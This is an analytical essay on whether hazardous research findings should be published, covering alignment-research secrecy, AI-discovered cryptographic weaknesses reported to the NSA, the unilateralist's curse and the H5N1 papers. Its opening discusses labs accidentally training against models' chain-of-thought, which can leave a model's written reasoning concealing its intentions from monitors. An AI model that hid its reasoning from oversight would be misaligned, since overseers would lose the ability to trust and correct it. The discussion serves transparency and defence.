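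The case for publishing this finding is strong. A malicious developer could in theory use it to make a model less candid, but would learn little new. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* describes an earlier OpenAI paper that had already warned of the effect. Other companies had also exposed written reasoning to training by mistake, so secrecy would have kept the problem from few people who mattered. Publication helps defenders a lot, because any developer can check its own training for the same problem and correct it quickly. Developers need a description of the problem and its consequences to do this, but not Google's training code.

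Two other companies' disclosures show how outsiders use such information. Anthropic reported that it had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training reward in about 8 percent of episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that such a failure would be dangerous in more powerful systems and made the model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. The post also said that the error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had affected two other models, but it encouraged Anthropic to keep disclosing such incidents.

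OpenAI found that it had made an error similar to Anthropic's and published evidence that the damage was limited. An outside researcher reviewed that evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. OpenAI's conclusion is more reassuring than Google's figures, perhaps because the amount of exposure or the kind of task differed. Researchers can try to find out why only because both companies published their results.

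Disclosure brought Anthropic public criticism, and a company that expects only criticism may keep its next mistake to itself. But embarrassment does not count under the test, because it is not an information hazard. Researchers with a safety finding that could help AI systems evade oversight, by contrast, should first share it privately with the people who run that oversight.

### The dispute over publishing alignment research

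Some alignment researchers would publish almost nothing. They think people must learn to align very capable systems before anyone builds them, so they judge a result by whether it helps alignment more than capability. Both kinds of work can use an insight into how models function, but far more people and money go into capability, so these researchers expect most insights to help capability more. They apply the same reasoning to ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to an idea can spread it further.

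People who hold this view admit that withholding findings makes alignment research harder. They think it is still worthwhile because alignment needs more years of work in which each step depends on the last, so faster capability progress sets it back more.

Their opponents reply that nobody checks or uses unpublished safety work. They also think it is much harder to help capability research by accident than the cautious side supposes. Large laboratories see more ideas than they can try, and they ignore most of them until someone shows good evidence that one works. Outside researchers don't know what these laboratories already use, so they tend to overestimate how new their own ideas are. If they are too worried to test or discuss an idea, they may never discover that it is worthless. Some fear that this caution now limits what people let themselves think about, as well as what they publish.

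Even critics of secrecy would reconsider publishing a trick that experiments had shown makes training cheaper. A loose idea about how models might work is much less risky to publish, because evidence that an idea works is usually worth more to a company than the idea itself.

One proposal reduces the rest of the disagreement to arithmetic. It treats alignment and capability as two quantities, each with a threshold, and assumes that things go well if alignment reaches its threshold first. Suppose the world adds *A* units of alignment and *C* units of capability a year, and a particular finding adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capability. Publishing the finding brings the alignment threshold *a/A* years closer and the capability threshold *c/C* years closer, so publishing helps if *a/A* is greater than *c/C*, or equivalently if *a/c* is greater than *A/C*.

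Suppose the world adds 10 units of alignment and 100 of capability each year, and a finding adds 1 and 5. Publishing it advances alignment by about five weeks and capability by less than three, so it improves the odds of solving alignment in time, even though it adds five times as many units of capability as of alignment. A finding that isn't pure alignment work is still worth publishing if its ratio of alignment to capability is higher than the average for everyone else's work.

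Nobody can measure these units, and a single number for alignment doesn't show whether a result addresses the hard part of the problem. The model still shows where the two sides disagree. The cautious side thinks most work called alignment has a small *a* and a large *c*. The open side thinks *c* is usually close to zero for an untested idea, and *a* is close to zero for anything its author keeps secret.

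### MIRI and Conjecture

Two organizations tried withholding as a general policy. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was one of the first groups to work on alignment, announced that it would keep its results internal unless it specifically decided to release one. It did this partly so that its staff could follow any line of thought without worrying whether the result would be safe to share. This is an advantage of a blanket rule, at least for the people working under it.

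In December 2020 MIRI announced that its leaders considered the research it had begun in 2017 largely a failure and would look for other approaches. By 2024 its main work was public communication and policy. Outsiders had seen little of the research, so they couldn't point out errors at the time and may now repeat approaches that MIRI already knows don't work. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since alignment is a hard problem and plenty of open research has failed too.

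Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, designed a more detailed system. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classified projects as secret, private, or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Named groups, such as the staff of another organization, could know about a private one, and anyone could know about a public one. The policy covered information that would speed up the arrival of very capable AI, especially faster ways to train models. It even treated Conjecture's interest in a published training technique as something to hide, because that interest might draw attention to the technique.

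The company kept the lists short because it calculated that a leak becomes more likely with each person added. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. At 99 percent each it is 74 percent, and at 90 percent, 4 percent. Employees were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible, and the company would fire anyone who leaked it intentionally. Employees who were asked directly could say that they were following a policy of not discussing certain things.

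Conjecture also acknowledged in its policy that secrecy has a drawback, because nearly all ideas are "brain food", valuable because other people can build on them. Yet the policy made secrecy much easier to impose than to lift. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and the company would normally agree. Making a private project public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, so one cautious person could keep a useful safety result from everyone else.

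Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, but there seems to be no public account of how well it worked. In 2023 the company announced a research program to build AI systems that reason in ways people can follow, and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, became a prominent campaigner for limits on AI development. The policy's lasting contribution is probably its practical detail, which other groups can copy without adopting its strong preference for secrecy.

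Private sharing between organizations is also difficult because researchers disagree about what is dangerous. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that people keep a secret if the person who told them considers it hazardous, even when they think the worry is absurd. If they don't, cautious researchers will stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them. The obligation doesn't cover things the listener already knew or later works out independently, so nobody can silence a whole field by declaring an obvious idea dangerous. One commenter suggested that the secrecy should last only as long as the listener would have needed to find the idea alone, such as a week.

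## Restricting a whole field of AI research: the case of code-breaking

A researcher can ask those five questions about one result at a time. Officials who expect a series of dangerous results from one field may prefer to restrict the whole field, as Congress did in 1946, but they need legal authority to do so. The Atomic Energy Act may already give them that authority over some AI models, though only for nuclear information.

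### Whether the Atomic Energy Act covers AI models

The argument that the Atomic Energy Act covers what a language model produces starts from the words "all data", which, read literally, include a secret detail of bomb design that a model generates. The government claimed in the *Progressive* case that a selection of public facts can be secret too. If so, the Act covers even more of a model's output, because a model trained on much of the public literature can combine such facts far faster than Howard Morland did.

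A lawyer could extend the argument from a model's answers to the model itself. The Act's criminal provisions cover anyone who passes on a document, plan, "model", appliance or other item "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. Congress presumably meant physical mock-ups in 1954, but a prosecutor could claim that a network's weights incorporate any secrets the network will output when prompted. On that reading, a company that published such weights would be communicating Restricted Data to everyone who downloaded them, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the release.

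This second step is much weaker than the first. The weights contain no passage on bomb design. A good enough model might work out a secret design from ordinary physics, as two physicists at Livermore did in the 1960s, and nobody would claim that those two incorporated Restricted Data before they started. If ability were enough, the government could ban any model that was good enough at physics. A court would probably want Congress to have said so. No court seems to have ruled on either step.

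Guilt would also be hard to prove. A model is not a person under the Act, so the offender would have to be the company or the user, and the offense depends on what they intended or had reason to believe. The seller of a general-purpose assistant usually has no reason to think that a particular answer will injure the United States. The Department of Energy could give the company a reason by warning it, but the warning would confirm that the answer was right, as the department's affidavits did for Morland's article. Without a warning, staff who lack clearances can't tell a real secret from a plausible mistake. They can block nuclear questions broadly to be safe, but then engineering students lose answers the government released decades ago.

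None of this helps anyone who wants to restrict code-breaking, because a flaw in a cipher is not nuclear information. In 1948, officials even declassified all of mathematics under the one law that makes ideas secret at birth.

### Two sets of findings about encryption

The current case involves two sets of findings, which early news reports sometimes ran together.

| | Lattice papers | Withheld findings |
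|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they concern | Two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers | Some of the encryption now in use, which neither the companies nor the government has named |
| What is public | The papers, since November 30 | That the weaknesses exist, since early December |
| Practical danger | None now, according to outside cryptographers | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |

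Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how Anthropic handled its results. In November, the company privately showed them to several cryptographers. A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then assessed them and found no practical break in any standard in use. Anthropic still lowered its long-run confidence in the mathematics behind the two standards.

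Much less is public about the other findings. Neither the companies nor the government has indicated whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break a cipher completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

The confusion between the two sets was understandable. Otto (2026) linked the NSA's December warning to the lattice papers, which had appeared two days earlier, in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) were more doubtful, because the agency had referred to several companies and had not changed its advice on the lattice standards. Anthropic and OpenAI settled the question on December 5 by writing that the weaknesses they had reported to the government were unrelated to the lattice papers.

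### From private reports to proposed rules

The government had a plan to replace older encryption before any of this became public. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order to speed up the change in federal systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* cites the risk that adversaries might collect American data now and decrypt it once large quantum computers exist. Two days later, the White House budget director sent agencies instructions in a memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026).

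Private talks between the government and the AI companies began around the same time. VandeHei reports, without naming sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a federal office that works on testing AI) about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed only that they had found weaknesses, reported them promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

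The dates of the pauses also come from unnamed sources. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. On November 30, The Information reported OpenAI's pause, and three days later The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement, in which the two companies do not mention a pause. Anthropic published the lattice papers during its reported pause, so the pause apparently did not stop it from releasing finished work.

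The government first spoke publicly on December 2, when the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies judged that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. That wording does not rule out a narrow threat or a later one. The NSA separately urged people who run the government's most sensitive networks to change their encryption faster. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the three AI developers, endorsed the effort the same day.

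The warning alarmed people, probably more than intended. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' statement of December 5 as part of a coordinated attempt to calm the public. A US official assured people that bank accounts were safe and that nobody needed to hoard food. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement alongside the companies' own, calling on AI developers to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in an agreement with the White House.

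On December 6 Reuters reported that the NSA had proposed clearances, a first look at findings, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. Its two unnamed sources said the agency had already shown the proposals to AI companies. Reuters could not establish how broadly the rules would apply, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

### What law could support the proposals

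A contract would be the simplest basis for restricting this research. If a company did code-breaking research for the NSA, the results could belong to the government, which could then classify them under the ordinary executive order and require clearances. According to Reuters, private employees who do sensitive government work often need clearances, but the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A contract would bind only companies that agreed to it. The Atomic Energy Commission used contracts this way in the 1960s, when it was unsure of its power over private research.

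The Commerce Department could also use export controls, requiring a license before a company shared certain unpublished methods with people abroad or with foreign employees in the United States. That would slow the spread of a finding, but it would not stop an American from working on ciphers at home or, by itself, let the NSA see the finding first. It would also revive the arguments of the 1970s to 1990s over whether government may license cryptographic ideas before scientists share them.

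Congress could create a real category rule by statute, but it would have to define the category. That is harder for cryptography than for bombs because so much of the relevant work is ordinary mathematics. The week before the NSA's warning, rumors spread that AI models were close to solving the P versus NP problem. A solution could matter a great deal for encryption, but Knodel notes that even a proof that P equals NP would threaten ciphers only if it led to efficient methods. If the rule covered such research, officials would review much of theoretical computer science, but excluding it could leave the field's most important discovery unrestricted.

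Anthropic and OpenAI described a narrower boundary for their own safeguards, which should keep models from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". The restriction would not cover a student breaking a toy cipher for homework or an engineer checking a company's old software for publicly known flaws. The boundary is still imprecise, because nobody can be sure at the start of a mathematical project that it won't end in an attack.

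The government has influence even without a law. Clayton based his appeal on commitments the companies had made, and the companies need to stay on good terms with the officials who examine their unreleased models. But this influence works best on a few large American developers, and it would do little to restrain a university group or a foreign company with a good model of its own.

### Time, theft and the government's interest

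The best argument for restriction is that replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing it in their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and to finish critical systems sooner. Google had been aiming for 2029 and has since sped up. Matishak and Martin report that the June order requires federal agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 for exchanging keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, and everything else by 2035. Otto reports that the order moved the main deadline from 2035 to 2030. On either account, much of the government will still be using older encryption for years after the companies finish.

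Replacing an encryption system doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed estimating how long the risk lasts by adding the years needed to replace a system to the years its messages must stay secret. If an agency replaces a system in 2030 and its last vulnerable message must stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes practical before 2040 can do harm. Keeping such an attack secret therefore has some value even after the system is replaced.

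That argument supports withholding the method, but it also shows that withholding offers limited protection. A mathematical secret is unlikely to last until 2040 when two AI companies have separately found weaknesses in recent months. Secrecy can give the most important systems time to change first, but the rest will probably have to change while others are finding the weaknesses for themselves.

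Theft is another worry. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and he notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. A pause reduces this danger because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist. But a thief who took the model could use it to produce the result, so the fear of theft is at least as good a reason to guard the weights. Better security also helps protect findings the companies already have, which a pause can't do.

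Sam Altman made a different argument on a podcast broadcast the day Reuters published its story. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and described encryption as something of a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He is right about that interest, since the government must protect its own communications and wants to read other people's. This is a reason to give officials a say, but it doesn't show that they should stop the research. OpenAI had defended such research in the joint statement a day earlier.

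### Why cryptographers want the research to continue

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the case for caution. Her *Fortune* article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination among AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and calls responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. But she distinguishes caution about disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical results will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

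Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of that lead.

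This comparison overstates the loss somewhat. Anthropic presumably went on improving its models during the pause, so it could resume with better tools than it had in October. A Chinese laboratory would also have to use its models on the right problems to find a weakness. But if it did find one and kept it secret, American defenders who had stopped looking might not know which systems were in danger. Soghoian's argument is therefore stronger against halting research than against withholding a method for a few months.

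Goldwasser also argues that people should trust a cipher because it has survived serious attempts to break it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new standard has a serious flaw, and that a year of searching with the best models would find such a flaw 80 percent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2 percent, whereas without a search it stays at 10 percent no matter how many years pass.

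The same calculation shows a less obvious drawback of secrecy. A year without bad news should reassure outsiders only if they expect the searchers to announce what they find. If a rule hid every serious flaw, the public would hear nothing whether the cipher was sound or broken, so their estimate should stay at 10 percent. A rule that allowed a short delay before a compulsory announcement would avoid most of this loss of information.

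This matters most for the new standards, because governments and companies worldwide are about to depend on them. Anthropic's lattice papers were the kind of test Goldwasser wants. They gave designers a reason to reconsider their safety margins without endangering anyone now. A rule based on subject alone would have covered those papers as well as the dangerous findings.

### Withholding a method and halting the research

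In 2026, the companies withheld their methods and reportedly halted further work, while the NSA warned the public. These three measures have different effects.

Withholding an attack method is compatible with issuing a warning, because most defenders don't need to understand an attack to replace a vulnerable cipher. The NSA told operators to list the public-key algorithms they use and to deal with equipment they can't update. Matishak and Martin report that the agency also told operators to remove several cryptographic methods it had never approved, without indicating that anyone had broken those methods. It suggested a larger version of an established cipher as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. This advice was broad enough to reveal little about where the weakness lies.

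Broad advice makes the work slower, though. Suppose an organization has 100 systems, ten of which use the weakened encryption, and can replace five a month. If it knew which ten, it could replace them in two months. If it has to work through all 100 in random order, it will take more than 18 months on average to reach the last of the ten. The government could reduce the delay by privately telling the operators of power grids, banks and military networks what to replace first, but each additional recipient could leak the information.

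The vagueness also encouraged rumors. Johnson describes people guessing that common ciphers had failed completely. Even the careful handling of the lattice papers led to rumors. Before Anthropic published, someone pointed readers on social media to the new review group's website, which had a list of eminent cryptographers and the promise of a statement. Knodel observes that people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe, although it was meant to provide calm advice. An early statement of what was not in danger might have prevented some of these rumors. The companies provided one on December 5, three days after the government's warning.

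Halting the research is harder to justify, because it gives defenders no extra time against anyone who continues it. A short halt can still be sensible while a company secures its models and agrees on who will receive its findings, but the case for it weakens once those arrangements are in place. One of Reuters' sources complained that leading American companies were at a virtual standstill just when attention had turned to weaknesses in long-established ciphers.

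The reported proposals would be less drastic than the pauses in one respect, because research could resume among people with clearances. The NSA also has its own cryptographers, who can presumably keep working regardless of what the companies do. But limiting the research to cleared researchers would exclude many of the people who have been best at finding flaws.

### Researchers who could lose access to their own work

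US security clearances go almost entirely to American citizens, but the AI companies employ experts from all over the world. If clearances became compulsory, the companies would have to obtain exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify the work of non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

The Atomic Energy Act has the same consequence for an inventor without a clearance, but in cryptography it would affect many more people. Much of the best work comes from outside the United States. Two Belgians designed the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher the US government adopted in 2001 and still uses, and two Israelis published differential cryptanalysis. A foreign researcher who expected to lose access to a discovery would have good reason to make it elsewhere. The rule would then push skilled people,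 some of them with useful knowledge, toward laboratories the NSA can't inspect.

Exemptions could reduce this loss, but officials would need to grant them before the work began. A researcher can't easily explain why a project deserves an exemption when nobody yet knows what it will find.

### The undisclosed evaluation framework

The government already has a voluntary framework for evaluating the most capable AI models, but it has been reluctant to reveal how the framework works. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, officials met their August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework gives the government 30 days to examine a model before release. The tests and the thresholds that determine which models must be tested are classified. The framework was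 not classified, but it was still not public as of August 3.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because publishing them would spoil the tests and might show an adversary which weapons or methods officials fear most. Officials have less reason to hide the thresholds, since they could publish a passing score, or the amount of computing power that triggers a review, without publishing the questions. A developer might then build a model just below the line, but every speed limit and tax bracket has the same problem. There seems to be even less reason to keep the public from reading a document that officials had not classified.

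OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had at least reviewed a draft, but a smaller company had to guess whether its next model would qualify, or ask officials who might not answer. A wrong guess matters little while the system stays voluntary, but it would matter much more if the NSA's restrictions on cryptography became compulsory and used similar hidden thresholds. A university mathematician using a commercial model to study prime numbers might not know whether the model was on the list, whether the project counted as sensitive cryptography, or whether a result was significant enough to report.

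## Who should decide

The NSA's proposed first look would let one agency decide which discoveries about encryption other people may read. Premise 5, that some body deserves enough trust to restrict findings and later lift the restrictions, doesn't require that body to be a government. The author could decide, or the author's employer, a committee, or the journals and funders that researchers depend on. These candidates differ in what they know and want. The number of people who can act alone also matters, even when all of them are competent and mean well.

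### The unilateralist's curse in numbers

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) presents a simple model in which several people can each take some action, such as publishing a finding. Each wants to act only if it would benefit everyone. Each person's estimate of the action's value equals the true value plus a random error, with no bias toward publishing. The harm arises because any one of them can act alone, so the person with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

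Suppose publishing has a true value of −1, and each researcher's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between −2 and 0. A researcher wrongly publishes when the error is larger than +1, which happens 16 percent of the time. If five researchers have the finding and any of them can publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 percent. If a majority must agree, at least three researchers have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to 3 percent.

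A veto creates the opposite problem. If publishing has a true value of +1 and any of the five can block it, they suppress a good finding 58 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can stop a resolution that the others support. Conjecture's rule that every member of a project had to agree before the project became public has the same weakness.

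Auctions produce a similar effect, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. The winner may have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Majority voting does well in this example because the errors are independent. Real colleagues have often read the same papers and trained in the same places, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The table gives the percent chance that a finding with a true value of −1 gets out. In the middle column, half the variance of each person's error comes from a mistake that all five share.

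| Rule | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher decides | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Any of five can publish | 58 | 41 | 16 |
| Three of five must agree | 3 | 11 | 16 |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because a group that thinks alike is less likely to include someone far more optimistic than the rest. They also make a committee less useful, since five people who share every error decide no better than one. An outsider who knows somewhat less about the subject may therefore improve a decision more than a fifth colleague would, because the outsider makes different mistakes. A vote also won't correct for a shared motive, such as when all five own shares in the company that profits from silence.

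Researchers can also reduce the curse by requiring a higher estimate of a finding's value before they publish. They can do this without talking to one another, which helps when discussion might spread the finding. If each of the five published only on an estimate above 1, instead of above 0, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall from 58 to 11 percent. A finding with a true value of +1 would still be published 97 percent of the time, since only one of the five estimates has to exceed 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more generally that people who allow for the curse largely escape it. To choose the threshold, though, researchers have to guess how many others have the same finding, which is hard to know in a competitive field.

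*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their advice. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would presumably have lost a vote among the people with clearance to read them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successes better than failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept the curse in check in the past.

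That answer is reasonable, but Ellsberg's case also shows how much the outcome depends on who votes, because he might have won a vote among the public. Bostrom and colleagues raise the related problem that people who think a line of work is too dangerous tend not to take it up. A vote among those who hold a finding therefore tends to leave them out, which biases it toward publication.

### Comparing the candidates

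| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose | Who can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | The finding in detail, but little about who might misuse it | Credit for being first | Colleagues, usually after publication |
| The company | The finding and the weaknesses of its own products | Profit from silence, embarrassment from candor | Customers, investors and regulators, who can't see what it withholds |
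| A committee with outside members | What the author and its experts tell it | Little, if the members have no conflicts of interest | Anyone, if it publishes names and reasons |
| Journals and funders | Many findings in the same field | Prestige from important papers, results from grants | Their field, or the legislature that pays them |
| The government | Secret intelligence about rivals | Blame for disasters, and sometimes a use for the finding | Courts and legislators, who may not see the evidence |

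Authors understand their results best, but they can miss a danger outside their own specialty. The Berkeley physicists who published a step toward plutonium in 1940 had not connected their result with fission. Authors also compete for credit, and a researcher who waits may lose it to one who doesn't. Both problems, along with the unilateralist's curse, played a part when Joliot's group published in 1939 while most of the other physicists were willing to wait.

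Journals can stop only papers submitted to them. After two biology papers in the early 2000s raised fears about weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions and seek outside advice on the worrying ones. Bostrom and colleagues think this agreement may have helped, although it had no legal force. It would help less in AI, where researchers post much of their work on preprint servers or company websites without waiting for an editor. Funders can act before anyone has done the work, but the largest AI companies pay for their own research.

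A government can draw on secret intelligence, but its incentives favor withholding too much. The public will blame an official who releases a finding that leads to a disaster, but will rarely hear about a useful finding that an official kept back. An agency that breaks codes has a further conflict, because a flaw is more useful to it while nobody else knows about it. A national decision also binds only one country. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every country follows its own law, the most permissive one decides for the rest.

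### Commercial reasons for silence

Companies usually decide whether to withhold AI findings today, and they have reasons to do so that are unrelated to danger. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy.

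According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher doubted that the company would now publish its papers on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a more troubling claim from the same story, that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's.

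These accounts come from unnamed scientists, some of whom had left the company. A six-month delay is also shorter than many journals take to print a paper. But "strategic" means valuable to Google, not dangerous to the public. A paper showing that Google's model is worse than a rival's is not an information hazard. A paper revealing a weakness in OpenAI's model might be one, in which case Google should tell OpenAI privately, as people do when they find software flaws.

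Safety reports can have the same problem. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter from lawmakers about the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published a six-page summary three weeks after making the model available. The lawmakers complained that the summary contained no substantive detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had taken part. They said the company had failed to honor a commitment it made at an international summit. Google DeepMind defended its conduct.

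Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them, such as Google's account of the accidental penalty on written reasoning in 2026, which brought it no obvious commercial benefit. Outsiders can't tell why a company withheld a paper, but the company could remove some of the doubt by recording, for each one, whether it feared misuse, competition or bad publicity. Trade secrets are legal, so a company that admits to keeping one doesn't need a committee's approval, but a company that claims to be protecting the public should have to show somebody the danger.

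### The bird flu papers

The best-documented case of a committee making this kind of decision comes from biology. H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people and doesn't spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two groups with American funding made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, sent one to *Nature*.

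The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both manuscripts. The experiments were important because scientists had not known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals. The board feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for the work. Its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), issued on December 20, proposed a compromise in which the journals would publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would allow someone to repeat the experiments.

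Although this was only a request, both journals held off on publishing the papers, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. The government said it was working on a way to give the missing details to people who needed them for public health. The compromise depended on that promise because health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds would need to know which mutations to look for.

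Other countries had an interest too. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) lists an official statement from December 30 in which the World Health Organization (WHO) voiced concern that the research could undermine an international agreement on preparing for pandemics. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They didn't end it until January 2013, and even then researchers with American funding had to wait for the government to settle its rules.

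At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the authors presented new data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30, when it questioned them, heard from flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific revision.

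The majority thought the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations they described did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details might improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States withheld information relevant to their health. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, and that his paper was therefore "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that monitoring systems at the time could make much use of the mutations, and worried that focusing on them might distract from other mutations that arose in nature.

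The 18 experts thus disagreed largely about a fact, how lethal the altered virus was, even though they had read the same paper and heard the same briefings. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes Kawaoka's view that the board had come to better understand the work's public health value. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained afterwards that officials had chosen an agenda and speakers that favored publication. Whoever picks a committee's speakers can lead its members into the same error, and voting doesn't correct an error they share.

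The government accepted the board's advice in April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

It is hard to say whether the board was right in December, in March, or both times, since the manuscripts and the evidence had changed in between. There is no public sign that anyone has misused the papers, but anyone who had would be unlikely to disclose it. The board's procedure had strengths. The board changed its mind when it learned more, publicly explained both sides of a split vote, and delayed the papers by about four and six months, which is shorter than most secrecy orders last.

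It also had two serious weaknesses. First, the board didn't see the work until it was ready for print, after Fouchier had already described it at a conference, even though the board itself argued in its report that people should deal with such risks early in a project. Second, limited disclosure turned out to be unavailable. In March the board still saw a "pressing need" for a way to share sensitive details with selected people, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Without one, in practice it had to choose between publishing the details and keeping them from health officials as well as terrorists.

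### From reviewing papers to refusing grants

American policy on dangerous biology has since shifted from reviewing finished papers to reviewing proposed experiments. On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the government introduced a review of research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. Aftergood (2012) noted in *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* that officials might classify a risky project or end its funding. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It revised its review rules in 2014, 2017 and 2024.

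In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. The White House missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. Meanwhile, projects that officials had paused remained on hold.

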